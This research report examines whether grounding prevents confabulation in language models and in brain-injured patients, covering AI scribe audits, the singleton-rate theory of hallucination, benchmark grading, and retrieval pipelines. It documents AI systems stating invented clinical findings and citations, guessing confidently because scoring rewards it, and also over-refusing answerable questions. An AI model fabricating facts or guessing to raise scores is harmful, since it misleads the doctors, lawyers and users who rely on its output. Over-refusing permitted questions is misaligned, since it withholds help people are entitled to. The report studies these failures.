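# Whether grounding stops confabulation in language models and in people

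## What confabulation and grounding mean

Large language models are computer programs that write text. They run chatbots like ChatGPT and many tools that search, summarise or take notes. They sometimes state false or unsupported things as fluently and confidently as true ones. AI researchers usually call this hallucination, but some writers prefer confabulation, a word from psychiatry for false statements that people make in good faith. Grounding means tying a model's statements to good sources instead of relying on its memory, and many people hope it will stop confabulation.

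A model can have its source and still add to it. AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, are a simple example. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, gave every company that wanted to sell scribes to Ontario's doctors the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), nine of the 20 approved systems fabricated information. Some notes included the line "no masses found" or reported anxiety, though nobody in the recordings had discussed either. Others proposed blood tests or a referral for therapy that no one had mentioned.

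Two recordings per company are enough to show that this happens, but not how often. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Glauser (2026) reported physicians' objections that the tests date from 2024, that models have become more accurate since, and that doctors are expected to review every note. These are fair points about risk, but they don't explain how a detail missing from the recording gets into the note. Explaining that requires looking at how a model produces text.

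### How a language model answers

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text in front of it and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, until it picks a token that marks the end. If x is the text supplied and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

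P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the tokens already written, so if an early word is wrong, the program picks later words to fit it. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one. It rarely does so at low temperatures, and raising the temperature gives more variety and more errors. Because the program sometimes picks less probable tokens, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

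The probabilities come from training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which developers then train further into an assistant. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that generative models approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, and that this kind of prediction can produce accurate or inaccurate text. The formula above has no separate term for truth. Training often makes a well-documented fact likely, and it can make a plausible falsehood likely in the same way.

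A model's parametric memory is what it has stored in its weights. Its context is what it is shown when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and images. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates parametric memory with a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Without a document to consult, the model in the example relies only on its weights and names Haruki Murakami, but Jon Fosse won. Adding the prize announcement to the context should make "Jon Fosse" far more probable.

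A document changes the model's input, but the weights learned in training still shape its output. Clinical notes contain lines like "No masses found", so a model trained on them may well assign that line a high probability whether or not anybody examined the patient. This is a likely explanation of the Ontario notes, though the auditors did not look into causes. Some of a scribe's errors start earlier, when it turns speech into text. One geriatrician told Glauser that his scribe had written that a patient from Iran was from Iraq.

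### The clinical word and its rivals

In medicine, confabulation is a symptom, most often of brain damage or dementia. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, whose memory is impaired after damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly reports that he is married and has four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months. He has been married for 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Clinicians call his first wrong answer primary confabulation and the story he tells to defend it secondary confabulation. Henry believes what he says, so he is not lying. He fills the gap in his memory with something plausible given the rest of what he knows.

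*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018), a review of patients with damage to two connected brain regions, defines confabulation as the unintentional production of false memories and cites its nickname, "honest lying". Patients typically speak with conviction, and a few act on what they say, for instance by taking a train to a job they held when they were young. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial, reports that patients also have a strong feeling of being right and resist correction.

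The case for applying "confabulation" to machines is mainly that "hallucination" is inaccurate. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a language model has no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality; it is "making things up". They concede that "hallucination" is more familiar and evocative. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the newer term is more considerate of people with mental illness and makes it clearer that no malice is involved. The psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation" for chatbots, but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition software, which sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke. By that distinction, an AI scribe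 could both hallucinate and confabulate. Both words compare a program to a patient, and how far that comparison holds is disputed.

Researchers who use the word "confabulation" do not agree on its meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, which means they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the program's random picking. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D) under identical instructions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort wrong answers into three classes and use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite kind of error, one that persists through every rephrasing and every change of settings. The sotorasib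 error is a confabulation under the first definition but not the second, because some runs produce the right answer.

Researchers also use "hallucination" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Liu and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the word's history. It entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean false statements about the world.

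In this report, confabulation means a false or unsupported statement that fills a gap and that a person or a model presents as true without intent to deceive. For a model, "without intent" excludes deliberate deception but implies nothing about sincerity or belief. A model that repeats an error from its training data is misinformed, as de Boer and colleagues put it, and has not confabulated, because it isn't filling a gap. Few counts of "hallucinations" separate the two, so this report keeps that term when describing studies that use it.

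### False and unsupported

The term "hallucination" has been used both for false statements and for statements that a given source does not support, whether or not they are true. A statement can have either fault without the other.

Whether a reply is true and whether its source supports it are separate questions. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. If it replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, the reply is true, but the passage doesn't support it. If it replies "221B Baker Street" and means a real resident, the reply is false even though the passage supports it. The second kind of case is easy to overlook, and it includes any faithful summary that repeats a mistake in the original document.

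Unsupported statements also come in two kinds. Researchers call those that contradict the source intrinsic hallucinations, and those that add information that isn't in the source extrinsic hallucinations. Notes from 12 of the 20 Ontario scribes contradicted the source by recording a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. "No masses found" is an addition. It might be true of a real patient, but only by luck, and a doctor who reads it would wrongly conclude that somebody had checked for masses.

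Liu and colleagues propose a formal definition to unify the competing usages. An evaluator chooses a reference world W, which can be a document, a database or the real world, and a policy P for deciding which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The evaluator splits the answer into atomic claims, single statements that can be checked one at a time. For an input x, each claim c receives a value T(x, c) of true, false or unknown. The answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Two careful researchers can therefore disagree about the Holmes reply because they have chosen different reference worlds.

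The definition can miss unsupported claims, as another of the paper's examples shows. A model has a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country with no real capital, and it answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. The capital counts as false, but the population counts as unknown because the document does not mention it, and an unknown claim alone does not make an answer a hallucination. By the same reasoning, "no masses found" could fail to count as a hallucination unless the evaluator adds a rule that whatever is missing from the recording did not happen. That rule is surely right for a medical note, but it is easy to forget, which is a good reason to count unsupported statements as confabulations in their own right.

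People who study human memory have had much the same argument. Older clinical definitions of confabulation require falsehood. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* quotes one that includes the phrase "false verbal statement about facts", and objects that the same process can produce a true memory or a false one. Bortolotti also prefers definitions based on missing evidence, since a person with no access to the relevant facts may still be right by accident. If Henry had said "30 years" by a lucky guess, his memory would have been no better.

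### Grounding, and three claims about it

Grounding ties a statement to something outside the speaker's memory. People hope four kinds of grounding will stop confabulation: accurate training data, retrieved documents, citations and sensory input. These act at different points in the process described above.

Accurate training data changes the model's weights. It ends up as memory, so it counts as grounding only in the loose sense that the memory was formed from good material. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents that seem relevant and puts them in the context before the model writes its answer. Sensory input, such as a photograph or the recording of a consultation, also enters the context, after software converts it into a form the model can process. Citations are part of the answer. A citation gives readers a source to check, but it does not make the sentence before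 it any truer.

Discussions of all four tend to blur three claims that need different evidence.

Testing whether grounding reduces confabulation means comparing how often the same model confabulates on the same questions with and without the source. The result may vary with the model, the subject and the quality of the source. It also depends on what the researchers count. Liu and colleagues ask what was measured when a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". A model could contradict its documents less often and still make as many false statements about the world as before.

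The claim that grounding eliminates confabulation is far stronger than the claim that it reduces it, and one sound counterexample disproves it. The Ontario notes are a counterexample for the scribes of 2024. Two of the doctors who spoke to Glauser show how easily people move from the weaker claim to the stronger one. Henry Li, an emergency physician, said that models have become much more accurate. Ian Pun, a family physician who built his own scribe, said that it does not hallucinate when he tells it to use only the transcript and infer nothing. Li's claim is modest and plausible, but Pun's would take a lot of checking to establish. If a doctor compared 300 notes with their transcripts and found no inventions, the true rate could still be as high as about one note in a hundred, by the usual 95% standard.

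The claim that some architecture could eliminate confabulation includes systems that nobody has built, so failures of present-day scribes do not refute it. Proving it would require a design and a reason why that design cannot produce an unsupported statement. A perfect test score would not be enough. NIST calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". If that is right, better sources alone will not remove them from models of the present kind, but other designs might not share the fault.

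## Why accurate training data still leaves made-up answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained only on true text will still produce some false text. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech. A revised version appeared in the journal *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

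"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a question about its first author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The training data probably gave the date rarely or never, and the model produced one anyway, since an error copied from the data would more likely have been the same each time. The first half of the paper's argument is about why training on true text leads to guesses like these, and the second half is about why further training does not remove them.

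### From writing valid text to recognising it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid, a task they call Is-It-Valid. A model that writes only valid answers must give almost no probability to invalid ones, so in a sense it already classifies texts as valid or invalid. Anything that makes the two hard to distinguish should therefore cause errors in writing too. The comparison is useful because statisticians have studied classification errors for decades.

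To make this exact, they divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. The Is-It-Valid test takes half its items from the training distribution and half at random from the errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. They then prove that

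error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The correction |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The correction δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two appears in both kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate. The classifier may also reject valid texts. If these make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test, and a calibrated model also puts about 30% of its output below the cut-off. Hardly any of that output can be valid, because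 there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again twice the 15% misclassified.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the classifier's cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

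### The part calibration plays

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The formula accounts for this through δ, the gap between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of the training distribution above it. If people in the training text usually give the date when the subject comes up, a model that always declines puts all its output on a reply the text seldom contains. Its δ is then close to 1, and the lower limit on errors disappears.

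Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. The condition on δ is much weaker because it compares totals at only one cut-off, and even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it.

The first stage of training tends to make δ small. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that occurred. Suppose 40% of the training text lies above the cut-off but only 30% of the model's output does. Raising all the probabilities above the cut-off by the same factor, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would lower the loss. Once training reaches a point where no small change lowers the loss, δ must therefore be near zero.

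Measurements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fit this account. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but this match, called calibration, was much worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. The evidence is indirect. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that their theory concerns the calibration of free text, which is different from calibration on a multiple-choice test.

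So the bound applies to base models, which are trained to match the statistics of text. Developers can train an assistant to depart from those statistics, and a model built to decline questions it can't answer correctly need not hallucinate at all.

### Facts that appear only once

The formula does not include how often a base model will meet a question it cannot answer, so Kalai and Vempala used an estimate devised by Alan Turing. He estimated the chance that the next item drawn will be missing from a sample as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If an item removed from the sample at random appeared only once, the remaining sample does not contain it. The share of such items therefore estimates how often a fresh item would be new.

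Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If the data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. If each person comes up as often in new birthday questions as in the training text, about 20% of those questions will be about someone whose birthday the data never give.

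The model has no information for answering those questions. It imitates text in which people state dates, so it states one too, and is right about one time in 365. Its overall error rate is about 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%. Every birthday in the training data was correct, and the model may have memorised all of them, including those that appeared once. Its errors are about birthdays missing from the data, and we can estimate how many are missing from the number of singletons.

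The theorem itself is a little more cautious. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections come to about two percentage points and the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With one million examples it falls to about 8%, although the best estimate is still 20%. The theorem has a ceiling as well. An algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly when it has seen none makes errors at close to the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the floor much.

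The 20% is a share of questions, not of people. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, and models rarely get it wrong. If every question were about someone known only from a short obituary, models would make errors at a rate far above the singleton rate.

### What the proof assumes

The proof applies only to arbitrary facts, where the right answer is effectively random and knowing other answers does not help. Birthdays are close to arbitrary, but sums are not, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to numbers it has never seen. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains the corresponding assumption in Kalai and Vempala's work, which is that the model has no reliable signal for separating true statements from false ones outside its training text.

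The proof also assumes that the training data are free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. The error rate can be lower, though, if facts are not arbitrary. For example, a model asked for a stranger's native language can do much better than chance if the stranger has a Finnish name.

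Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) press this objection in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. Kalai and Vempala treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. On that assumption, a model would almost never discover anything, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. But in science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a reasonable chance of being true. If that chance is one in two, a model should produce about one discovery for every hallucination on the frontier.

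In one study, researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They counted a discovery when a model exactly reproduced a result from after its knowledge cut-off. The models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. This doesn't undermine the argument about birthdays, but it weakens the case for treating every guess as a defect, because a guess is useful when someone can test it and knows it is a guess.

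Some errors don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though there is only one. The answer can be found by counting letters, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted correctly. Models also make errors when a problem is too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key, or when a question is unlike anything in their training data. Accurate training text would eliminate only the mistakes that models copy from it.

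The singleton rate cannot explain every made-up answer. Kalai and Vempala note that models are notorious for inventing references, which the theory gives no reason to expect, since most published articles are mentioned in many places. Models may invent them because their weights have limited room and must store many other things as well as titles.

### Testing the bound

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Miao and Kearns (2025) reported the first experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Their "monofact rate", the share of facts seen exactly once, is a singleton rate.

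The researchers first tested bigram models, which choose each word by looking only at the one before it. They trained the models on true records of films, each giving two actors, the title, the director, the genre and the year, and set the monofact rate by changing how often records were repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A hallucination rate below the monofact rate is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and these models became less calibrated as the monofact rate rose. The 20% in the birthday example is therefore not a forecast for a poorly calibrated model.

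Next they trained four versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language model, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in training. To test the role of calibration, they also made models overconfident on purpose by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. In the smallest T5 model, miscalibration rose and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

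These results support the general relationship between rare facts, calibration and errors. Miao and Kearns did not test the exact inequality because effect sizes varied too much between models. Their models were also tiny by current standards. The experiment would be hard to repeat on a frontier model, since it requires knowing how often each fact appears in the training data and retraining the model with different frequencies.

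### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train a base model into an assistant partly to reduce false answers, and this training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think it fails to do so largely because of how developers grade models.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower on average than abstaining. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and one with a 1% chance earns 0.01, while abstaining earns none. Students face the same incentive in an exam without negative marking.

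*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open-ended ones. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question has a fair chance of earning a point, so guessing always beats saying "I don't know". On an open-ended question, guessing beats it only if the model has some information better than noise. A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and one at a dissertation title earns practically nothing.

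Kalai and colleagues examined how ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, graded answers in mid-2025. Nine marked answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its suggested scores are 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a reply that admits ignorance could still score lower than one that contains errors.

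OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. An accuracy score counts only correct answers, so o4-mini ranks higher. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

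Such grading clearly rewards guessing, but it is less clear how much of today's confabulation it causes. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing a leaderboard would change the models developers produce. The evidence that models respond to the rewards used in training is stronger. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had rarely abstained, with a new reward designed to reduce hallucinations. It then declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, another factual test, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. However, it gave somewhat fewer correct answers overall, and most of its remaining answers were still wrong.

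### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how sure a model must be before it answers. In the preprint, each question comes with a confidence target t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, though the preprint prints 2. The slip matters, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of 67%, while the instruction would still demand 75%.

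The Nature version uses "open-rubric" evaluations, in which the prompt states the scoring rule. In the wording given by Moon (2026) in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t. An abstention earns t points, a correct answer one point and a wrong answer zero. This rewards the same choices as the penalty system, without anyone having to work out a penalty. The table applies each system to the question with 60% confidence.

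| Grading | Average score for answering | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0 | Answer |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | −3.0 | 0 | Abstain |
| Open rubric, t = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Answer |
| Open rubric, t = 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Abstain |
| Open rubric, t = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Abstain |

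Negative marking is an old idea, and some national exams use it. The newer suggestions are to state the confidence target in the question and to change the main benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests. If tests keep their penalties secret, no single model can do best on all of them, because how often a model should guess depends on the penalty. If each test states its target, one model can adapt to all of them. OpenAI argues for changing the main benchmarks because a few good hallucination tests have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing.

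The Nature article includes a case study of four frontier models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Moon, they abstained more often as the target rose, but not enough. At the 75% target, a program that declined every question would have scored 0.75, while the models' scores, converted to the same scale from those Moon quotes, were 0.67 to 0.74. At the 90% target, the program would have scored 0.9 and the models 0.75 to 0.80. All four models therefore answered many questions on which they were less reliable than the rule required.

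Moon then tested twelve versions of four small open models, and the results were worse. At a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised that rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher target made the models abstain slightly less. The models responded to the wording of the prompt and hardly at all to the number in it, so a high abstention rate does not prove that a model is weighing its confidence.

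Frontier models may well do better, but other evidence suggests that they do not fully adjust to penalties for wrong answers either. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told 11 frontier models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, up to 100. Moon reports that stated penalties only partly changed how often the models declined to answer.

None of this refutes the proposal, because it aims to change what developers train for, and these models had probably had little practice with such rules. Moon trained one of the small models, with mixed results. After training with targets of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at the easier 30% target, where it should have answered more. After training with four targets, it answered fewer questions as the target rose, as it should (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%), but its choices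 still failed a stricter test that Moon had set in advance.

### What search can and cannot fix

If made-up answers come from missing facts, looking the facts up seems a natural remedy. Kalai and Vempala say their analysis supports letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one compiled only from its own training data. Such a database can contain a title that the model's weights don't store. Search can also find a birthday that was never in the training data, which reduces the number of questions the model cannot answer.

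Kalai and colleagues accept that search and retrieval reduce hallucinations, but say they are not a complete solution. The argument about grading applies to any model, including one with a search engine. When a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still gives the model a better score for guessing than for admitting that it found nothing. A search also wouldn't necessarily help a model that miscounts the letters in a word the user has typed. OpenAI adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, with or without search, because no one can find the answers to some questions.

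The theory explains much less about errors a model makes when it has been given the right document. The bound depends on facts the model cannot know, and here the fact is in its context. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict or add to a source it has been given, since a program could in principle check each answer against the source and discard the bad ones. They also note that models still do this, even when told to use only the source.

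## Where errors enter when a model works from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation involves several steps, and a mistake at any of them can reach the answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers. When a user asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real order from a federal court in Virginia, with a date and citation. Judge Brinkema wrote the order, and it isn't notable, since it has been cited only once outside its own history.

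### From the question to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, developers cut their documents into short passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the system turns it into numbers too and fetches the closest chunks. Many systems add a keyword search. A second model, the reranker, compares each chunk with the question and puts the most relevant first. The top few go into the context of the language model along with the question, and the model writes the answer.

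A search of this kind returns the closest chunks in the collection, even if none is useful. The database had no opinions by Judge Wilgarten, but the order in *Luther v. Locke* contains the word "judge" nine times, and the plaintiff's name is William Luther. Magesh and colleagues think this resemblance to the query explains why the search returned the order. The model then received a question about a judge's opinions and a document that looked like one, and it wrote a sentence connecting them.

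Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a standard system and collected its failures at each step. One question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The relevant chunk explained that "the country" faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The search missed this chunk because the name "Philippines" was in another one, and the system gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography.

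Another question was which of two defendants, Price or Torres, received the longer prison term. The correct answer was Price, who got eight years. The search found both prison terms, but the reranker placed Price's too low for it to reach the model. The model answered that Torres's was longer, at four years, and added that Price's was not in the context.

The model also introduces errors when it writes its answer. When the researchers asked for the medical history of a patient called Mendoza, the model generated a history of Parkinson's disease with tremors, but according to the hospital records, he was generally healthy before his symptoms began.

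### Which step is to blame

Leung and colleagues put 3,108 English questions to their system, and it got 832 wrong. An automatic classifier assigned each wrong answer to the first step that failed, with about 29% assigned to splitting the documents, 31% to the search, 7% to the reranker and 33% to writing the answer. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time. When the researchers labelled 377 wrong answers by hand, they attributed 43% to the search and 25% to the writing.

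They then cut the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the same model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. All of the reduction came from the steps before writing. Errors at the writing step rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and those that the classifier labelled as fabricated content rose from 34 to 53.

Leung and colleagues conclude that fabrication is relatively rare in such systems, but their conclusion depends on a narrow definition of fabrication and on attributing each error only to the first step that failed. In the case of Price and Torres, the reranker failed first, but the model could still have replied that it had only one of the two sentences. Better retrieval would have prevented this error by giving the model the missing fact, and so would a model that declined to make the comparison without it.

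Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated search errors from later errors by making the search very easy. They gave a small open model 293 claims to check and let it search only small collections of relevant evidence. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the evidence settled them, and for 33 of these the complete evidence was in the model's context. The model itself gave that label in 15 of the 33 cases, and an automatic check overturned its verdict in the other 18.

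One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The search returned a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but gave "supported" as its final verdict. The automatic check found no passage to back that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information". A user would see only "not enough information" and might reasonably blame the search.

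When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to the full collections, which include some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Finding the evidence clearly matters, but more searching may not be the answer. Many newer systems let the model decide when to search again and what to look for, which Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call agentic retrieval. None of the methods of this kind that Pavlíček and colleagues tested recovered the lost accuracy. Most of these tests used a single model with nine billion parameters, and a stronger model might make better use of extra searches.

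Passing more text to the model also has a drawback. Models often overlook evidence in the middle of a long context, an effect called "lost in the middle". Mishra and colleagues cite it as a reason why longer contexts alone do not solve the problem. The extra text may also contain no extra evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the retrieved text contained enough information to answer questions from three sets. That share rose a little when the text grew from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000.

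### Passages that do not contain the answer

A passage can be on topic without answering the question. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it gives enough information for a plausible answer. Suppose the question is what country Ali lives in, and the passage says he lives in Paris. This is insufficient because Paris could be in France or Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require the information to be true, so a sufficient context can still be wrong.

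In one comparison, the same models did better overall with retrieved documents than without them, which is the main argument for retrieval. But they also declined to answer less often with documents.

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

The clearest case is Gemini, which declined every question when it had no documents and so gave no false answers. With documents, it answered about four questions in five and got many more right, but it would not have given any of its wrong answers without the documents. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. Whether the extra correct answers justify the new errors depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

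Models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory and others were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of them. The researchers therefore combined a rating of the context with the model's own confidence to decide when to decline. This raised accuracy on the questions the system did answer by 2–10%.

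Models can also learn to judge their evidence better. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models to estimate, before answering, their chance of being right given the evidence so far. On medical diagnoses and questions that combine several facts, the training cut the Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) by up to 60%. The estimates depended on the particular evidence in the context, not just on the context's length.

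Joren and colleagues tested models that are now old. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models, including Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1. It started with questions that the leading models answered correctly, then introduced a defect into the passage or the question. A passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or no longer name the chief executive the question was about. Because the models could answer the original versions, their failures on the altered ones must come from the defect.

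The best model correctly refused 73.0% of the questions it should have refused when working from a single document, but with several documents the best model managed only 47.4%. Larger models and longer reasoning did not help. However, a refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so a model that declined to answer from a contradictory passage but called the information "missing" was marked wrong, although it had made nothing up.

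A test of whether a model refuses when it should also needs to measure how often it refuses when it shouldn't. In the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

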